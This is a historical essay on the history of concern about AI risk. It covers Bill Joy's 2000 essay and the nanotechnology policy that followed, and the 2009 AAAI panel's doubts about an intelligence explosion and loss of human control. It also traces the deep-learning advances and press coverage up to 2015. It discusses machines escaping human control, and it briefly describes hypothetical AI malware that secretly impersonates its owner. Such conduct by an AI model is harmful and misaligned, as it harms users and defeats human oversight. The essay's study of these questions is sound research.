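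The House of Representatives held its hearing on 9 April 2003. In the hearing charter, printed in *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), staff of the House Committee on Science wrote that many experts had dismissed Joy's predictions as science fiction, but that his article "did energize a debate". They added that Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about a swarm of murderous nanoscale robots, had brought Joy's concerns to a wider public in November 2002. President Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act on 3 December 2003. The act requires the research programme to address ethical, legal and environmental concerns and to include public discussions such as citizens' panels.

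Bennett and Sarewitz think Joy's essay was perhaps as important as the growth of the field and the new federal money in making nanotechnology a public subject. They read the Act as a response to a debate that started at about the time he published. Their press figures can't show how much Joy contributed, because annual counts don't separate the effect of an initiative launched in January from that of an essay published in March, and much of the coverage was about laboratory breakthroughs.

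Most of the policy had other origins. The plan to study social effects followed the Human Genome Project's example and a 1999 recommendation by the presidential committee on information technology, which Joy co-chaired. He may therefore have contributed as much to this research through the committee as through his *Wired* essay. A congressional aide who helped draft the Act told Bennett and Sarewitz that linking social and technical research was "common sense". Senate aides pressed for a research centre because they thought the University of South Carolina, in the home state of their committee's senior Democrat, would be well placed to win it.

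Many legislators at the hearing also brought up genetically modified food, usually as an example of a good technology that public mistrust had damaged. Supporters of nanotechnology had a large budget to defend and had just seen another industry lose its customers, so funding some research into people's worries was an inexpensive way to protect that budget. AI had no new federal initiative in 2000 that public fear could endanger.

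Joy's fear found little support even within nanotechnology. Mihail Roco, who led the federal initiative, and Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, both strongly opposed Drexler's ideas. Supporters of the initiative argued that Drexler's self-copying machines were impossible, or that nobody could stop the research. At the hearing, the committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, called grey goo "the most extravagant fear" about nanotechnology and said he did not share it. Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University, thought many of the proposed ways to build self-replicating devices were untenable. She wanted money to find out whether tiny particles in products such as cosmetics were harming people.

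Bennett and Sarewitz suspect that the scientists had a motive besides the chemistry. If uncontrollable replication were possible, there would be a strong case for stopping some of the research, and they write, "Because relinquishment is unthinkable, self-replication must be deemed impossible." They admit this is speculation. Such a motive would explain why the criticism was so persistent, but it doesn't affect whether the chemistry was right.

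Something similar happened in Britain. The physicist Neil Gershenfeld, in an article quoted on the blog Afflictor, writes that in 2003 a worried Prince Charles asked the Royal Society, the national academy of science, to assess the risks of nanotechnology and self-replicating systems. Gershenfeld mentions this just after Joy's essay, but only the order of events connects them. The ETC Group, a campaign organisation that had fought genetically modified crops, had been writing about nanotechnology since 1999, and was more concerned with health, the environment and who would profit than with runaway machines. Fewer than 30 percent of people polled for the Society's 2004 report had heard of nanotechnology, so there was no mass panic about it.

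AI came up at the Washington hearing almost by accident. Brad Sherman, a Democrat from California, told the witnesses that intelligence was "the most explosive thing in the universe" and asked each of them how long it would take nanotechnology to produce an intelligence greater than any human's. He advised them to pick a date far enough away that no one would hold them to it. Kurzweil said 26 years and Colvin said 45. Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute said 25 to 30, and was surprised that anyone had asked. Langdon Winner, a political theorist, said, "Actually, I hope never." By then Sherman had used up his five minutes.

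The U.S. Congress did mention the question in law, listing nanotechnology's possible use "in developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity" among the concerns to be considered as the technology was developed. According to Bennett and Sarewitz, that language reflected the worries of a single representative, very probably Sherman. In 2004 the NSF included the same concern in a long list in its call for proposals for a Center for Nanotechnology in Society. Apart from a few small organisations founded in these years, this was about the closest anyone came to an institutional response to the danger from AI. It owed at least as much to Kurzweil, whose forecast Sherman cited, as to Joy.

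The messenger explanation doesn't easily fit this comparison, since the same famous engineer warned about both technologies. The institutional explanation fits better, because nanotechnology had a growing federal programme, officials with a reason to answer public fears, and an earlier programme to copy. The capability explanation is still plausible in a modified form. Assemblers did not exist, but nanoscale science was visibly advancing, and scientists published 23,015 papers with "nano" in the title in 2003, whereas AI had a reputation for failure. A field's general progress may have mattered more to politicians and journalists than whether anybody was close to building the dangerous version.

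### Whether the essay slowed nanotechnology

Pethokoukis gives Joy's essay a larger role and regrets its influence. In 2024 he argued that the National Nanotechnology Initiative began with promises of Drexler's kind of nanotechnology but never pursued it, "possibly" because of the dangers Joy had described. The public got better coatings, fabrics and lubricants instead. If he is right, Joy nearly achieved relinquishment in one of his three fields, although nobody announced it.

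The initiative's supporters had borrowed Drexler's promises. In April 1998 Lane, then director of the NSF, told Congress that manufactured objects might one day repair themselves. But the decision to leave out Drexler's assemblers seems to predate Joy's essay. Roco had set out in the mid-1990s to build a research programme free of what he saw as exaggerated claims. He organised a review of research around the world in 1997, chaired from 1998 the government working group that designed the initiative, and presented the plan to the White House in March 1999, a year before Joy published. Under the plan, chemists, physicists and materials scientists would continue the sort of work they already did.

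There is also no direct evidence that Joy's concerns affected the congressional debate in the summer of 2000. Senators worried about duplicated research and about how the NSF would manage so much new money, but then raised spending by 72 percent.

A weaker version of Pethokoukis's claim is more plausible. Scientists already disagreed about Drexler's molecular machines, and Joy's essay may have made it politically necessary for officials to avoid anything that copied itself. Drexler later accused the initiative's leaders of neglecting molecular machines because they feared that public concern about the dangers might interfere with their funding. He was an interested party, but his account fits the motive that Bennett and Sarewitz suspected. Even then, the essay slowed progress only if Drexler's machines would have worked, and Smalley and Colvin thought much of the idea was chemically hopeless.

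### Joy after the essay

Joy meant to follow the essay with a book. By December 2003 he had written two manuscripts and published neither. He told Reiss that the first was a wake-up call, which he thought people no longer needed after September 2001. The second was about what to do, but he was not satisfied with his prescriptions. "You don't get two shots at something like this," he said, "so I'm holding off."

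Joy had dismissed most of his critics as not having thought very hard, but he was more interested in those who asked what needed to be done. He admitted that he had left solutions out of the essay on purpose, because they would have made it less striking. As a result, the warning that got him on to CNN gave sympathetic engineers nothing to work on. Shortly after the essay appeared, he published a brief list of suggestions in the Washington Post, but few people noticed it, and he wished it had received more attention.

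Joy left Sun in September 2003, after 21 years, and later became a partner at the venture-capital firm Kleiner Perkins. He kept returning to the danger he had described best, and in *How much do we need to know?* (Huang, 2006), a *New Scientist* interview, he argued for limiting access to information that could give malicious individuals unprecedented power. Earlier that year, his firm had announced a $200 million initiative to invest in defences against pandemics and biological attack. So some money did eventually follow Joy's warning, but it went to biology. The $200 million was about 30 times what AI Impacts estimates everyone spent on AI safety in 2016.

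The journalist Steven Levy later asked Joy, in an interview for Backchannel, whether AI threatens humanity. "Funny, I wrote about that a long time ago," Joy replied. He now thought genetic technology was the really dangerous kind, because it is compatible with human biology and can therefore be contagious, and he called the gene-editing tool CRISPR "almost shockingly powerful". He also saw clear ethical risks and danger in AI, but he was working on clean energy and did not know how to slow AI down. He had decided to spend his time creating things people need instead of trying to prevent what threatens them, saying he was "better at inventing stuff than lobbying".

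## The AAAI panel of 2008–2009: its task, its findings and how it was reported

Eight years after Joy's essay, AI researchers examined the fear of runaway machines, largely because people outside their field kept raising it. Eric Horvitz told The New York Times he had felt that AAAI would eventually have to make "some sort of statement or assessment". He thought something had changed in the previous five to eight years, and that technologists were "replacing religion". Singularity University offered its first courses in the summer of 2009, to prepare a "cadre" to help society cope with the changes ahead. A film of Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* was also forthcoming.

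Horvitz also knew the older and more careful version of the argument, I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. The blog post *Imagining the Singularity in 1965* (2009) cites John Markoff, who wrote the Times story, as saying he had learned about Good's idea by interviewing Horvitz.

Horvitz and Selman had broad terms of reference. The panel was to consider when and how machines might match or surpass human abilities, and to review and respond to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences". It was also to consider steps people could take in advance, including guidelines for research and policies to constrain autonomous systems. The promise to address "the myths and potential realities" of public anxiety suggests that Horvitz expected to find some myths, but a panel that followed these terms closely could have alarmed people. The same blogger, who had thought the meeting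 didn't sound very interesting, read the terms two weeks later and was impressed by how seriously AAAI was taking the subject.

### The members and the meeting

The 25 members were eminent and came from many parts of AI. Sebastian Thrun had led the team that developed Stanley, a driverless car that won a race across the Mojave Desert in 2005. Tom Mitchell was a leading figure in machine learning, and Andrew Ng later became a well-known sceptic about AI risk.

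In *Smart machines*, a New Scientist article, Campbell (2009) described the panel as a mixture of AI scientists, roboticists, and ethical and legal scholars. This overstated its variety. A few members, including the philosopher Margaret Boden, had interests of that kind, but nearly all were AI researchers. Wallach and Allen (2009), in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, remarked that nobody from their own field, machine ethics, had taken part. Nobody from the two institutes that worked on AI risk had taken part either. So the panel assessed the case for an intelligence explosion without hearing from the people who had spent the most time developing that case. This is defensible in that AI researchers were the best judges of how far AI had come, but they had no special expertise in what a machine much cleverer than its makers would do.

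Horvitz and Selman divided the members into three subgroups. David McAllester, of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, chaired the one on "Pace, Concerns, Control, Guidelines", which dealt with AI risk. Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California chaired a subgroup on the nature and timing of disruptive advances, and David Waltz of Columbia University chaired one on ethical and legal challenges.

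The members began discussing these subjects by phone and e-mail in mid-2008 and met at Asilomar the following February, probably on the 21st and 22nd. AAAI gives those dates for its photograph of the meeting, which shows 19 of the 25 members. The New York Times gives 25 February, but that was a Wednesday, and Campbell says the members met over a weekend. The chairs' report says only that they met at the end of the month.

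They gave their first public account in a one-hour session at a conference in Pasadena on 15 July. According to the programme, IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), six members spoke and the two chairs moderated. Newspapers reported the panel's views later that month, and the chairs published an interim report in August.

### What the panel concluded

The interim report has fewer than 2,000 words. Horvitz and Selman began its discussion of AI risk by complaining that the public, science fiction writers and futurists tend to dwell on radical long-term outcomes and overlook the many opportunities and problems of ordinary AI systems. They treated Kurzweil's utopia and the robot uprisings in films as versions of the same thing, because both frighten people with the prospect of radical change and often involve losing control of machines.

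McAllester's subgroup reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion and research on rules for autonomous systems, some of them similar to Asimov's laws of robotics. It reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". It suggested telling people outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists were comfortable.

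The chairs did not explain why in the interim report. Campbell came closest to giving a reason, reporting that most members doubted an intelligence explosion would happen in the foreseeable future because no existing project could lead to a system capable of improving itself. That is a good reason not to expect an explosion within a few years, but a much weaker reason not to expect one in 2030 or 2040, which is what Vinge and Joy had been worrying about.

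The same subgroup also saw value in more research on understanding and verifying how complex computer systems behave. Verification means checking, ideally by mathematical proof, that a system will always stay within set limits. Some panellists wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish the forms it might take. They thought this technical work would help to show how likely each form was and what risks it carried.

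This recommendation is hard to reconcile with the advice on outreach. If nobody had yet defined an intelligence explosion well enough to study its likelihood, scientists had little basis for assuring the public that it was unlikely. Perhaps different panellists were behind the two recommendations. One can also reasonably doubt a prediction while it is still vague, as Myhrvold did with Joy's. But it would have made more sense to do the research before reassuring the public.

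The chairs also left out the panellists' estimates of when human-level AI might arrive, which might have unsettled readers. Tambe's subgroup had set out to study the timing of disruptive advances, but the interim report calls it the subgroup on "Shorter-Term Challenges" and gives no dates. According to Campbell, panellists had said at Pasadena that they agreed unanimously that human-level AI was possible in principle, and that their estimates of when it might arrive ranged from 20 years to 1,000. The low end is 2029, about when Joy and Kurzweil expected it. Campbell doesn't say how many members gave an early date, and human-level AI need not lead to an intelligence explosion.

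Tambe's subgroup said more about the near future. It wanted more research on using AI to protect people's privacy and on helping people and machines work together. The second area included machines that could explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties, and smooth ways of passing control back to a person.

The subgroup also considered what criminals and hostile governments might do with AI. Future malware could learn about a particular person over a long period and then secretly do that person great harm. The chairs knew of no such attack and recommended research on defences before one happened. Campbell gives the panel's example of a smartphone virus that reads the phone owner's messages, diary and bank details, then impersonates the owner with little outside help. Most researchers thought they could build one, and Mitchell said that if they could, so could organised crime.

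Waltz's subgroup asked who should be liable when an autonomous system causes harm that nobody foresaw, especially in decisions about medical treatment or the targeting of weapons. It also discussed machines that appear to care about people but have no such feelings. Horvitz had built one himself, an experimental medical system described in The New York Times. It asks about symptoms and, when a mother reports that her child has diarrhoea, replies, "Oh no, sorry to hear that." A physician told Horvitz that this was a great idea and added, "I have no time for that." The subgroup recommended bringing in ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars, few of whom were on the panel.

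These findings are sensible, and several concern human control in a modest sense. For example, a doctor who can't tell why a machine recommended a treatment has lost some control over it. But the panel treated such problems as separate from the loss of control that people feared, and as more deserving of attention.

### The comparison with Asilomar in 1975

Horvitz and Selman met at Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975. Biologists had recently learned to combine genetic material from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA, and had halted some experiments because of the possible hazards. Over 140 biologists, physicians and lawyers attended the meeting, which led to safety guidelines that allowed the work to continue. The meeting became the standard example of scientists taking responsibility for a dangerous technology before a disaster happened.

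The chairs shared the biologists' aim of social responsibility and hoped to write a report as crisp and easy to digest as the one from 1975. However, they wrote that "the symbolism stops there", and that they had chosen Asilomar mainly because it was "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". The biologists had met during a moratorium, facing rapid developments and an urgent need to respond, while AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", at a pace that its researchers called somewhat disappointing.

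The chairs then qualified this, writing that AI methods were still advancing, that more of them were being used in the real world, and that toolkits would soon make sophisticated methods available to developers outside research. This may explain why the same scientists were disappointed with AI in the interim report but "impressed and alarmed" by it in The New York Times, since progress towards a thinking machine seemed slow while ordinary AI was spreading quickly.

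Campbell drew a different contrast with 1975. Genetically modified crops did not yet exist when the biologists met, whereas AI was already vacuuming floors, helping lifeguards spot drowning swimmers and choosing routes for drivers. By this comparison, AI researchers were meeting later in their technology's development than the biologists had, not earlier. Both contrasts can be right, because the chairs were thinking about future machines that might escape control, while Campbell was writing about AI already in use.

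In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from 2015, Selman added that the 1975 experiments had posed an immediate risk to the researchers as well as the public, and that physical containment had done much to address it. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban lethal autonomous drones, but that it would be much harder to restrict the technologies behind them, such as face recognition. Joy's proposal of relinquishment had run into the same difficulty.

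The moratorium was another difference between the 1975 meeting and the AI panel, though the chairs mention it only as background. Because biologists had stopped some of their experiments, the people who met in 1975 had to decide whether to resume them and under what rules. The AI panel had no such decision to make, and nobody's work depended on its conclusions.

### "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man"

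Markoff's story appeared on The New York Times website on 25 July 2009, before the chairs had published anything. According to *The Singularity* (Fortnow, 2009), a blog post by a computer scientist who knew several of the panellists, the newspaper put the story on its front page that Sunday. Fortnow thought the story "read a bit like a bad science fiction story". For the first week or two, most people could learn about the panel only from the press.

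The headline was "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". Markoff opened with a robot that recharges itself, unstoppable computer viruses and Predator drones, then wrote that the scientists were debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Later in the article, he reported that they thought HAL, the computer in *2001*, was a long way off, and that they generally discounted the idea of highly centralised superintelligences. They were worried instead about robots that could kill autonomously, which they thought already existed or soon would, and about criminals' use of AI and the loss of jobs. The headline linked their worry to machines outsmarting people, a danger most of them thought remote.

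Markoff had some grounds for writing about limits, though. The panel's terms of reference mentioned guidelines for research and policies to constrain autonomous systems. Markoff also reported that Horvitz was looking for ways to steer research away from a "technological catastrophe", and gave the example of doing some of it in a high-security laboratory. The interim report mentions no such laboratory and proposes no guidelines, and the name of McAllester's subgroup no longer includes the word "Guidelines". The chairs may have become more cautious after seeing the headline, or the laboratory may only have been an idea that came up in an interview.

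The Week's *When robots outsmart us*, a digest of reactions to Markoff's story, doesn't mention that the panel's scientists had mostly dismissed the danger in its headline. It describes AAAI as considering self-imposed limits on technology that could "run amok". It quotes one blogger who thought the fear of technology was a bigger threat than any robot, and another who saw advantages in robot police. A third listed some alarming news about robots and concluded, "No wonder the AAAI is worried."

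The chairs had recommended telling people outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely, but a very large number of people heard from their best-known piece of outreach that scientists were worried about such an outcome.

### What Mitchell and McAllester thought

Mitchell told Markoff that he had gone to the meeting optimistic about AI and thinking that Joy and Kurzweil were "far off in their predictions". He said the meeting had made him want to speak out more about "these issues", and the issue he named was the vast amount of data that companies and others collect about people's lives. He said nothing to suggest that he now thought Joy was right about intelligent machines, although his remarks could give that impression under the story's headline.

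McAllester, who chaired the subgroup that dealt with AI risk, disagreed with the majority. He told Fortnow that the singularity would definitely happen eventually, and could happen in the next couple of decades. He expected two milestones. The first was "operational sentience", when people could easily converse with computers, and he thought they would notice it when automated help systems became truly helpful. The second was an "AI chain reaction", in which a computer improves itself and the improved version does the same again, which is what Good called an intelligence explosion.

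Alexander (2015), in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, quotes a Pittsburgh newspaper in which McAllester called this an "incredibly dangerous scenario". McAllester was calmer on his own blog, where he wrote that nobody could really predict when human-level AI would arrive, so it was prudent to think about how to make it friendly. He expected the early stages to be safe, which would leave time for experiments before more dangerous systems arrived.

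The chairs reported none of this. They could fairly describe the panel as sceptical "overall", since one dissenter among 25 doesn't change the general view, but readers would want to know that the dissenter had led the subgroup that reviewed the question. Committee reports often include a minority opinion for this reason. Such an opinion in 2009 would have shown that a respected AI researcher could believe Good's argument, which most people then associated with Kurzweil.

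Fortnow disagreed with McAllester and thought the headline was silly, but his reasons were very different from the panel's. He thought that human beings are "more than Turing machines", meaning that they think in ways no computer could, and so there would never be a singularity. The panellists had unanimously accepted that human-level AI was possible in principle. One of Fortnow's readers compared him to the nineteenth-century chemists who believed that nobody could make organic compounds in a laboratory.

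### The replies

The people most worried about AI found the interim report late and thought little of it. Many of them wrote on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, where members complained that the panel had published a conclusion without an argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute later called MIRI, saw no evidence that the panellists had broken the question into parts, and suspected that they had only exchanged snap judgements. The economist Robin Hanson asked why he was so ready to dismiss distinguished experts, when he had not published a short version of his own case in a standard journal or asked the panellists for their reasons. Yudkowsky answered that he would gladly explain himself to Horvitz, but that senior AI researchers would probably ignore him even if he made a huge effort to reach them.

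Both men had a point. The panel had not given its reasons, and Yudkowsky's were scattered over more blog posts than a busy professor would read. A few dozen people from the two sides could have argued the matter out in a weekend, but nobody invited them to the same place until the Puerto Rico conference in 2015.

In the meantime, the interim report was used to argue against worrying. A commenter on *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011) notes that Hanson cited it against alarmism, and suggests that the panel was really protecting its members' research funding. The panellists did have reason to think about public opinion. Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 meeting, had warned in The New York Times that if scientists waited too long, the two sides would become entrenched, as they had over genetically modified food. But the panel's scepticism seems to have been sincere. Even in 2015, when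 he was arguing for more work on safety, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel had found them too alarmist.

Bill Hibbard, an AI writer at the University of Wisconsin, objected to the advice on outreach. In *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* (2010), he argued that machines much more intelligent than people would probably exist within the lifetimes of children already born, and that society should prepare for them. Yet he conceded the part of the panel's reassurance that concerned AI risk, that people might not have to fear losing control of the machines. He was more afraid of what their owners would do with them, such as supporting dictators with robot armies or buying themselves minds so superior that ordinary people could never catch up.

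The strongest criticism appeared in the 2012 book *Singularity Hypotheses*, which reprinted the panel's interim report as a chapter by Horvitz and Selman, with two short commentaries. In one of them, the computer scientist Itamar Arel read the report as a reflection of the field's disappointment and frustration at the lack of a breakthrough. He thought one might come in the not so distant future, and gave "deep machine learning" as an example of a promising new approach. He wrote that dismissing human-level AI might prove to be "a historical mistake of epic proportions".

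Vernor Vinge, who had popularised the idea of the singularity, wrote the other commentary. He was surprisingly friendly to the panel, even though it had doubted the singularity. He mostly listed points of agreement, above all the importance of better tools for collaboration. He added that the singularity was only partly about avoiding disaster, so "no one need cry in the wilderness for help". In 1993 he had argued that people could not confine a superhuman machine. If even he saw no need to raise the alarm in 2012, it is not surprising that AAAI didn't either.

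### The final report

Horvitz and Selman called their report interim because the panel was to publish a final one, but there is no sign that it did. The text reprinted in 2012 still says that the final report "has not yet been issued". Microsoft's research site lists only the interim version. AAAI's page about the panel, still online in 2026, has the chairs' report and the slides from Pasadena, and still refers to what the committee "will address in their report".

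In 2015 Barbara Grosz of Harvard, a member of the panel, listed its findings for an audience of AI researchers during a presentation of Horvitz's hundred-year study at Stanford, which grew out of the panel. Her list gives some idea of what a fuller report might have contained, since several of the findings are missing from the interim report or much weaker there. One was that technical surprises could cause a jump in what AI can do, with deep learning as the example. Another was the need to understand how to specify and control what a system does. Grosz also mentioned differences of opinion within the field about loss of control, and a clear sense that the exercise would be worth repeating.

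Grosz said the panel had named deep learning in 2009, which would have been remarkably perceptive, but she was speaking after deep learning had become famous and may have picked out, or added, whatever looked important by then. Selman remembered differently, and wrote in his 2015 slides that nobody had predicted the advance and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks. The account of disagreement within the field is easier to believe, because McAllester had described his views to Fortnow at the time.

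### Whether a reassuring panel could have started a wave

The panel's reassurance could have discouraged donations, since people rarely give money to prevent something that experts have just told them is unlikely, but most newspaper readers never received it. They read on the front page of The New York Times that leading scientists worried about machines outsmarting people, which is close to what a warning needs according to the messenger explanation. Press coverage of AI did begin to rise that year, but the money and organisations did not follow.

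This is only a weak test of the messenger explanation. A headline can reach the public, but a donor or young researcher who wanted to act on it would soon have looked up the scientists it cited and found that they were not very worried. The test does suggest that a frightening story in a prominent place achieves little when the experts it cites don't endorse it.

The panel wanted research on verifying what complex systems do, and some members wanted to study the intelligence explosion itself. The 2015 letter called for much the same kind of work and made it the main request, whereas the panel presented these proposals as qualifications to a reassuring message. Horvitz and Selman could have put the research proposals first without asking anyone to believe in the singularity, so a sceptical panellist could still have agreed.

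Even a more urgent version would have needed somebody to carry it out, and the chairs named no funder, set no deadline and assigned nobody to define an intelligence explosion. Horvitz's term as AAAI president was ending, and the panel had no staff. It did not even finish its report, which would have cost far less than a research programme.

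## Advances in AI and press coverage between 2009 and 2014

The best evidence for the capability explanation comes from Bart Selman, who co-chaired the 2009 panel and later explained why opinion had changed. In his slides for the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015, he recalled that the panel had wanted careful study of AI but had seen "no high urgency for immediate action". Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, and progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. The main reason he gave was that "machine perception is starting to work (finally!)".

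### Why perception mattered

For some 50 years, much AI research had been on programs that needed a person to describe the world to them. A planning program, for example, starts with a list of facts, such as that a cup is on the table, and a list of actions a robot can take. It then searches for a sequence of actions that gets the cup into the sink. Researchers became very good at designing the search, but they usually had to type in the facts themselves, because no program could reliably get them from a camera.

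Selman thought the same was true of automated reasoning, decision-making under uncertainty and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. His example was Stanley, the driverless car that won the 2005 desert race. He said it drove "blind", presumably meaning that its sensors could find clear ground without recognising what was in front of them.

A program that could turn camera images into facts would therefore make decades of other work more useful. Selman described RoboBrain, a project in which a robot learned from video to recognise what people were doing, then used existing planning methods to put together sequences of hundreds of actions. He expected further combinations of this kind to be "a game changer". He also thought significant problems remained, such as understanding a sentence in which a large ball crashes through a table "because it was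 made of Styrofoam". People know at once that "it" means the table, but he was unsure when a machine would.

His slides also list reasons for the faster progress. The main ideas behind neural networks dated from the mid-1980s, but the networks needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Selman took their success as evidence for Moravec's view that weak hardware had been holding AI back. Their success also made Joy's hardware forecast look better than it had in 2000, when nobody could explain how faster computers would become intelligent. Part of the answer turned out to be that a large enough network could learn from examples what programmers had failed to write down as rules.

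The other reasons were data labelled online by large numbers of people, big engineering teams such as the one behind IBM's Watson, and unprecedented commercial interest from Google, Facebook and Baidu. Omohundro (2015), in *2014—A Turning Point in AI And Robotics*, wrote that major corporations had invested billions of dollars in these technologies in 2014.

### Speech and images

The results that impressed researchers in 2014 were a sharp break with the previous decade, though later systems have overtaken them. In speech recognition, a standard test is to transcribe recorded telephone conversations and count the wrong words. According to *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015), a Cambridge team got 19.3 percent of the words wrong in 2000, the year of Joy's essay, which was impressive for its time. By the middle of the decade, the error rate had stalled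 at around 15 percent, according to *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (2017). IBM's 2015 system used deep neural networks to cut it to 8 percent, compared with an estimated 4 percent for a person.

So the panel probably met during a period of little progress in speech recognition, which fits its view that progress had been somewhat disappointing. The public had even less reason to be impressed, since most people rarely used speech recognition before 2010, as Hannun (2021) recalls in *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030*. He attributes the later improvement to huge sets of transcribed recordings, faster graphics chips and better learning methods.

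Image recognition changed more suddenly. From 2010, teams competed each year to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, after training their programs on about 1.2 million labelled examples from the ImageNet collection. A program could make five guesses for each photograph and was marked wrong only if all five missed. The early winners used measurements that people had designed, such as measurements of texture and colour, and trained a program to classify images by them (Russakovsky et al., 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*).

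In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the ImageNet image-recognition contest with a neural network that had 60 million adjustable numbers and worked directly from the colour values of the image. Training such a network means comparing its answer with the right one and correcting the numbers layer by layer, from the output back to the input. Krizhevsky trained the network on a computer with two graphics cards in his bedroom at his parents' house, according to Hsu (2025) in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*. Its error rate was 16.4 percent. The runner-up's was 26.2 percent, slightly worse than the previous year's winner, so without the Toronto team the field would have appeared to have made no progress that year.

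| Year | Winner's error on ImageNet | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | No contest yet | The panel meets; AI coverage in The New York Times starts to climb |
| 2010 | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | Watson wins at *Jeopardy!* |
| 2012 | 16.4% | First deep network in the contest |
| 2013 | 11.7% | Most teams use deep networks |
| 2014 | 6.7% | Hawking and Musk warn about AI |

A trained person who tried the task got 5.1 percent wrong. In February 2015, a month after the open letter, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported an error rate of 4.94 percent. The paper added that this did not mean machine vision was better than human vision in general, since people lose marks on tasks such as telling apart 120 breeds of dog. The organisers retired this part of the contest after 2017, when the winner's error rate was 2.25 percent, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

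Few researchers had expected this. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) quotes Hinton and two other pioneers of deep learning, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, as saying that the main kind of network used for images had been "largely forsaken" until 2012. According to Hsu, veteran computer vision researchers were not convinced even when Krizhevsky presented his results in Florence that October. But the Toronto group had already had success with speech, and the same approach now worked on photographs, which suggested that the method was general.

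### How far to trust Selman's account

If the capability explanation is right, people who changed their minds should be able to name the results that persuaded them. Selman named such results in 2015 and again in a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Bart Selman on the Promises and Perils of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In the podcast, he said many people had thought artificial neurons were far too simple, compared with real ones, to capture what goes on in a brain. The "big surprise" was that the simple neurons were good enough, and this helped convince him that machines would eventually reach general intelligence. He also accepted that AI could become an existential threat, although he did not know how soon.

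In December 2015, *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (Krakovna, 2015) described "a visceral sense of how quickly the field of machine learning is progressing". Attendance at the conference had nearly doubled in a year, to almost 4,000. Krakovna was a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and the conference came after the open letter, so this account is better evidence of the mood in 2015 than of what caused it.

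Selman's account also needs to be read with care. He had chaired a panel that played down the danger, and he may have found it easier to say that the facts had changed than that the panel had been too quick to dismiss it. He cited no survey for his "good fraction" of researchers. In 2015 he headed his list "Reasons for Change" and put it directly after a slide about the change in sentiment. In a later talk, *The Need for a National AI Research Infrastructure Initiative*, he reused the list under the heading "Reasons for Dramatic Progress". He probably meant the 2015 list to explain both the progress in AI and the change in sentiment, but it is a better explanation of why AI improved than of why researchers started to worry.

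Dietterich and Horvitz, two other members of the panel, saw the same advances and drew a milder conclusion. In *Rise of Concerns About AI* (2015), they wrote that the field had made "surprisingly little progress" towards general intelligence. They thought an intelligence explosion conflicted with what computer scientists understood about the limits of algorithms for learning and reasoning. They still wanted researchers to investigate the loss of control, even if the risks seemed "very small and far in the future".

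Horvitz had signed the open letter nine months earlier. So at least one prominent signatory had not been convinced by deep learning that the panel was wrong about runaway machines. But Dietterich and Horvitz also wrote that advances in AI had stimulated thinking about risk. This suggests a weaker version of the capability explanation, in which progress made safety research seem worth doing even to people who still thought a catastrophe very unlikely.

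### Thirty years of The New York Times

Newspaper archives provide a check that does not depend on memory. Fast and Horvitz studied New York Times articles published up to mid-2016. They picked out paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" and paid online workers to rate them. The workers nearly always agreed on whether a paragraph was about AI, but agreed only about 70 percent of the time on whether it was optimistic or pessimistic.

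Coverage of AI fell after 1987, when the industry failed to keep its promises, reached its lowest point in 1995, and began to rise steeply in late 2009. The share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control more than tripled, and because the total number of AI articles was also growing, the number expressing this fear grew even more. Complaints that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988 and became less common over the following decades. They picked up again towards the end, but many of the later ones were about past disappointments. This roughly fits the capability explanation, since reporters had largely stopped describing AI as a failure.

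Fast and Horvitz also looked at which of the newspaper's subject keywords were associated with AI in each period. Chess stood out in the late 1990s, while voice recognition and search engines stood out between 2005 and 2009. The keywords for 2010 to 2015 include driverless vehicles, computer vision and "doomsday". Nanotechnology appears only for 2000 to 2004, which may reflect the debate that Joy joined.

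However, a handful of articles could change the trend for loss of control, because the 231 mentions average fewer than eight a year. Some of them may also be mislabeled, since a label needed only one worker's vote. In the check on military uses of AI, requiring two votes would have removed every false label but missed 41 percent of the true ones, so the one-vote rule was a reasonable choice. If that rule was wrong about a fifth of the time for loss of control too, fewer than 190 of the mentions are real.

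One of those articles was The New York Times story about the panel. Fast and Horvitz quote its opening to illustrate the fear of losing control. The story was misleading, and the panelists mostly were not worried, but it still counted toward the measured growth in worry. The tripling is also measured from the 1980s to a period that includes 2014 and 2015, so on its own it does not show that this fear was growing before Hawking and Musk spoke.

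Fast and Horvitz checked whether the trend extended beyond one newspaper by training a program on the workers' labels and running it on Reddit posts about AI from 2010 to 2015. Fear of losing control followed much the same course there. This is some evidence of a broader trend, although news coverage may have influenced what Reddit's users wrote.

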